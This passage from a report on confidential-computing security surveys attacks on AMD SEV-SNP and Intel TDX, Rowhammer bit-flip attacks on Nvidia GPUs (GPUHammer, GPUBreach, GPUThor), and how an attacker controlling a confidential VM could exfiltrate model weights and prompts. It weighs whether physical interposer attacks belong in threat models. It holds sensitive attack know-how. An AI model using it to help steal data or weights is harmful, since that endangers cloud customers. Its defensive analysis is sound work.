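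Mior is within the scope of AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, which treats the BIOS as untrusted. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers a platform update in December. A cloud customer can't install either, but SEV-SNP's evidence includes firmware versions, so the customer can refuse a machine that reports an old one.

Mior is the latest in a series of attacks from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich. *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same table in 2025. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the later ones to AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor, which AMD designed mainly for speed:

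| Attack | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | the host changes the table while the security processor is setting it up |
| Fabricked | the security processor's writes go astray and never reach memory |
| BreakFAST | its reads and writes go to the network's control circuits |
| Staleus | it and the CPU cores see different versions of the same memory |
| Mior | its reads and writes go to the attacker's device |

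Each attack has its own cause, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. The researchers say Mior is unrelated to Fabricked and to AMD's fix for it. As long as the hypervisor can change how the network routes data, more attacks of this kind seem likely.

Other software attacks read data from inside the processor or interfere with a running program. Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, exploits data left in the processor's cache after a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key, but had modified the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. The team suggests that a real attacker could step through the virtual machine's instructions instead. AMD lists corrected microcode from August 2026 and scheduled the platform update for November. In *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and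 colleagues, a hostile host manipulates the stack pointer, which holds the location of a program's temporary data.

Intel's TDX software has also had serious flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found five vulnerabilities. The worst, rated 7.9 out of 10, could make a confidential virtual machine debuggable while it moved between servers, letting the hypervisor take it over completely. Intel supplied fixes for all five between September and December 2025, but in November 2026 *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported further critical flaws in TDX software.

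### Why an intact GPU can still lose its data

Suppose company A's H100 works exactly as Nvidia intended, but an attacker can read and change the memory of the confidential virtual machine that controls it. The attacker can steal data at three points:

- **Before it reaches the GPU.** The virtual machine holds each prompt in plaintext, as well as the weights while it loads the model.
- **On the bus.** The driver keeps the session keys in the virtual machine's memory. An attacker who copies them can decrypt what passes through the bounce buffer.
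- **After it reaches the GPU.** The GPU still takes commands from the virtual machine, so the attacker can change the software there to ask for the weights back. The copy engine encrypts them, and the virtual machine decrypts them.

If copying the 140-gigabyte model back takes as long as loading it, the theft would take about 12 seconds on a B300. The commands arrive over the right channel with valid keys, so the GPU can't distinguish them from company A's own.

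The wrapped key in Zage and colleagues' design would protect the weights before they reach the GPU, but not the prompts, which the virtual machine has to prepare. An attacker who could issue valid commands could still order the GPU to copy out the decrypted weights, unless the GPU also restricted its output.

### Changing bits without writing to them

Encryption and attestation rely on memory cells keeping their contents. Each cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU.

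Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) introduced GPUHammer, the first such attack on GPU memory. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, they cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit. One flip can do this much damage because it can greatly change the value of a weight. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 32,768.

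Nvidia advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. ECC stopped GPUHammer but could slow AI work on the A6000 by up to 10 per cent.

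With ECC off, flipped bits can also reveal data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that flipped bits in the A6000's page tables, giving an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. The program could read a language model's weights and another program's cryptographic keys. It could also take control of the host despite the IOMMU (the hardware that limits which host memory a device can reach). Two cloud providers were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

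The team reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid the team a $600 bounty.

GPUThor then showed that ECC is not enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to put much more stress on the target rows and caused up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer:

| GPU | Memory | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Tested with ECC on? |
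|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 73,000 | no |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,000 | no |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 378,000 | no |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,000 | yes |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 Mobile and Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | none found | no |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | none found | no |
| A30 | HBM2 | none found | no |

On the A6000, ECC appears to protect data in groups of 16 bytes. It corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but can misidentify three. In four of the card's memory banks, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct. It also caused one triple flip, which ECC treated as a single error and "corrected" by changing a fourth bit, so the GPU continued with the wrong data.

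Detected errors were also dangerous because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program. In that time, the program could use a corrupted page table to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. The silent triple error worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack gained access to memory in less than two minutes.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service has an easier task. The team caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000, and each one required a reset. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, the machine is unavailable about 23 per cent of the time.

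The GPUThor paper provides evidence of a host takeover with error correction (ECC) enabled for only one of the four vulnerable cards, the A6000. The researchers rented the other three and couldn't enable ECC on them, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstated the result when it reported host takeovers on all four with ECC on. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, almost four months after the team reported the problem. Administrators can watch for unusual numbers of corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and better protection inside the memory chips.

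These tests don't show whether an H100 or B200 is vulnerable. None of them used confidential mode, which Nvidia introduced with Hopper, a later generation than the vulnerable cards. The A30, the only card tested with high-bandwidth memory, uses an older type than they do.

Confidential mode would give an attacker fewer opportunities, because customers don't share a GPU in that mode. Encryption would also make bit flips harder to exploit on a card such as the RTX PRO 6000. If the card uses a mode like AES-XTS, the attacker can't choose the new value of a corrupted page-table entry.

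The Intel filings' plan to put several customers on one GPU would be more exposed, because company B could attack memory rows next to company A's weights. Separate keys for each customer might keep company B from reading the weights but wouldn't stop it from corrupting them. To detect the damage, the GPU would have to check a MAC on ordinary memory reads, which neither of the two Intel checking mechanisms does.

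### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will withstand attacks like TEE.fail. Intel announced in October 2025 that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Freshness checks slow a server down, so a customer may reasonably prefer to go without them and rely on physical security instead.

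De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. They say attackers could also gain access through technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery or governments that compel it. An attacker needs only minutes to install DDRop and can carry out the rest of the attack in software.

The makers' position is reasonable for hardware rented from a large, careful provider when the threat is an interposer in the server that holds company A's data, because guards, cameras and staff checks make it difficult to install one. Those measures don't protect against a key stolen elsewhere, perhaps from a server that the thief bought and took home.

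An attacker can also produce DDRop's forged measurement on their own server, if they divert company A's connection there. So the makers' exclusion relies on trustworthy people controlling every server whose evidence company A would accept, not just on physical security at one data centre.

If an adversary runs the data centre, the exclusion leaves out the attacker who matters most. The operator controls the hypervisor, the BIOS and the building, and has as much time as it wants. It could install an interposer after one inspection and remove it before the next. A company that put its model weights there would be relying on the operator to choose not to attack.

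| Where the model runs | Who can reach the memory modules | What company A can reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|
| Large, careful cloud provider | a limited number of supervised staff | useful protection from intruders and administrators, if it checks which machine it is using |
| Small provider that nobody inspects | the owner, at any time | protection from other customers, but little from the owner |
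| Data centre run by an adversary | the adversary, with specialists and equipment | no dependable secrecy for weights or prompts |

Renting the whole server doesn't solve this problem. Nvidia's bare-metal form is meant to keep out the hardware's owner, but the owner is the person best placed to open the case and reach the CPU's memory modules.
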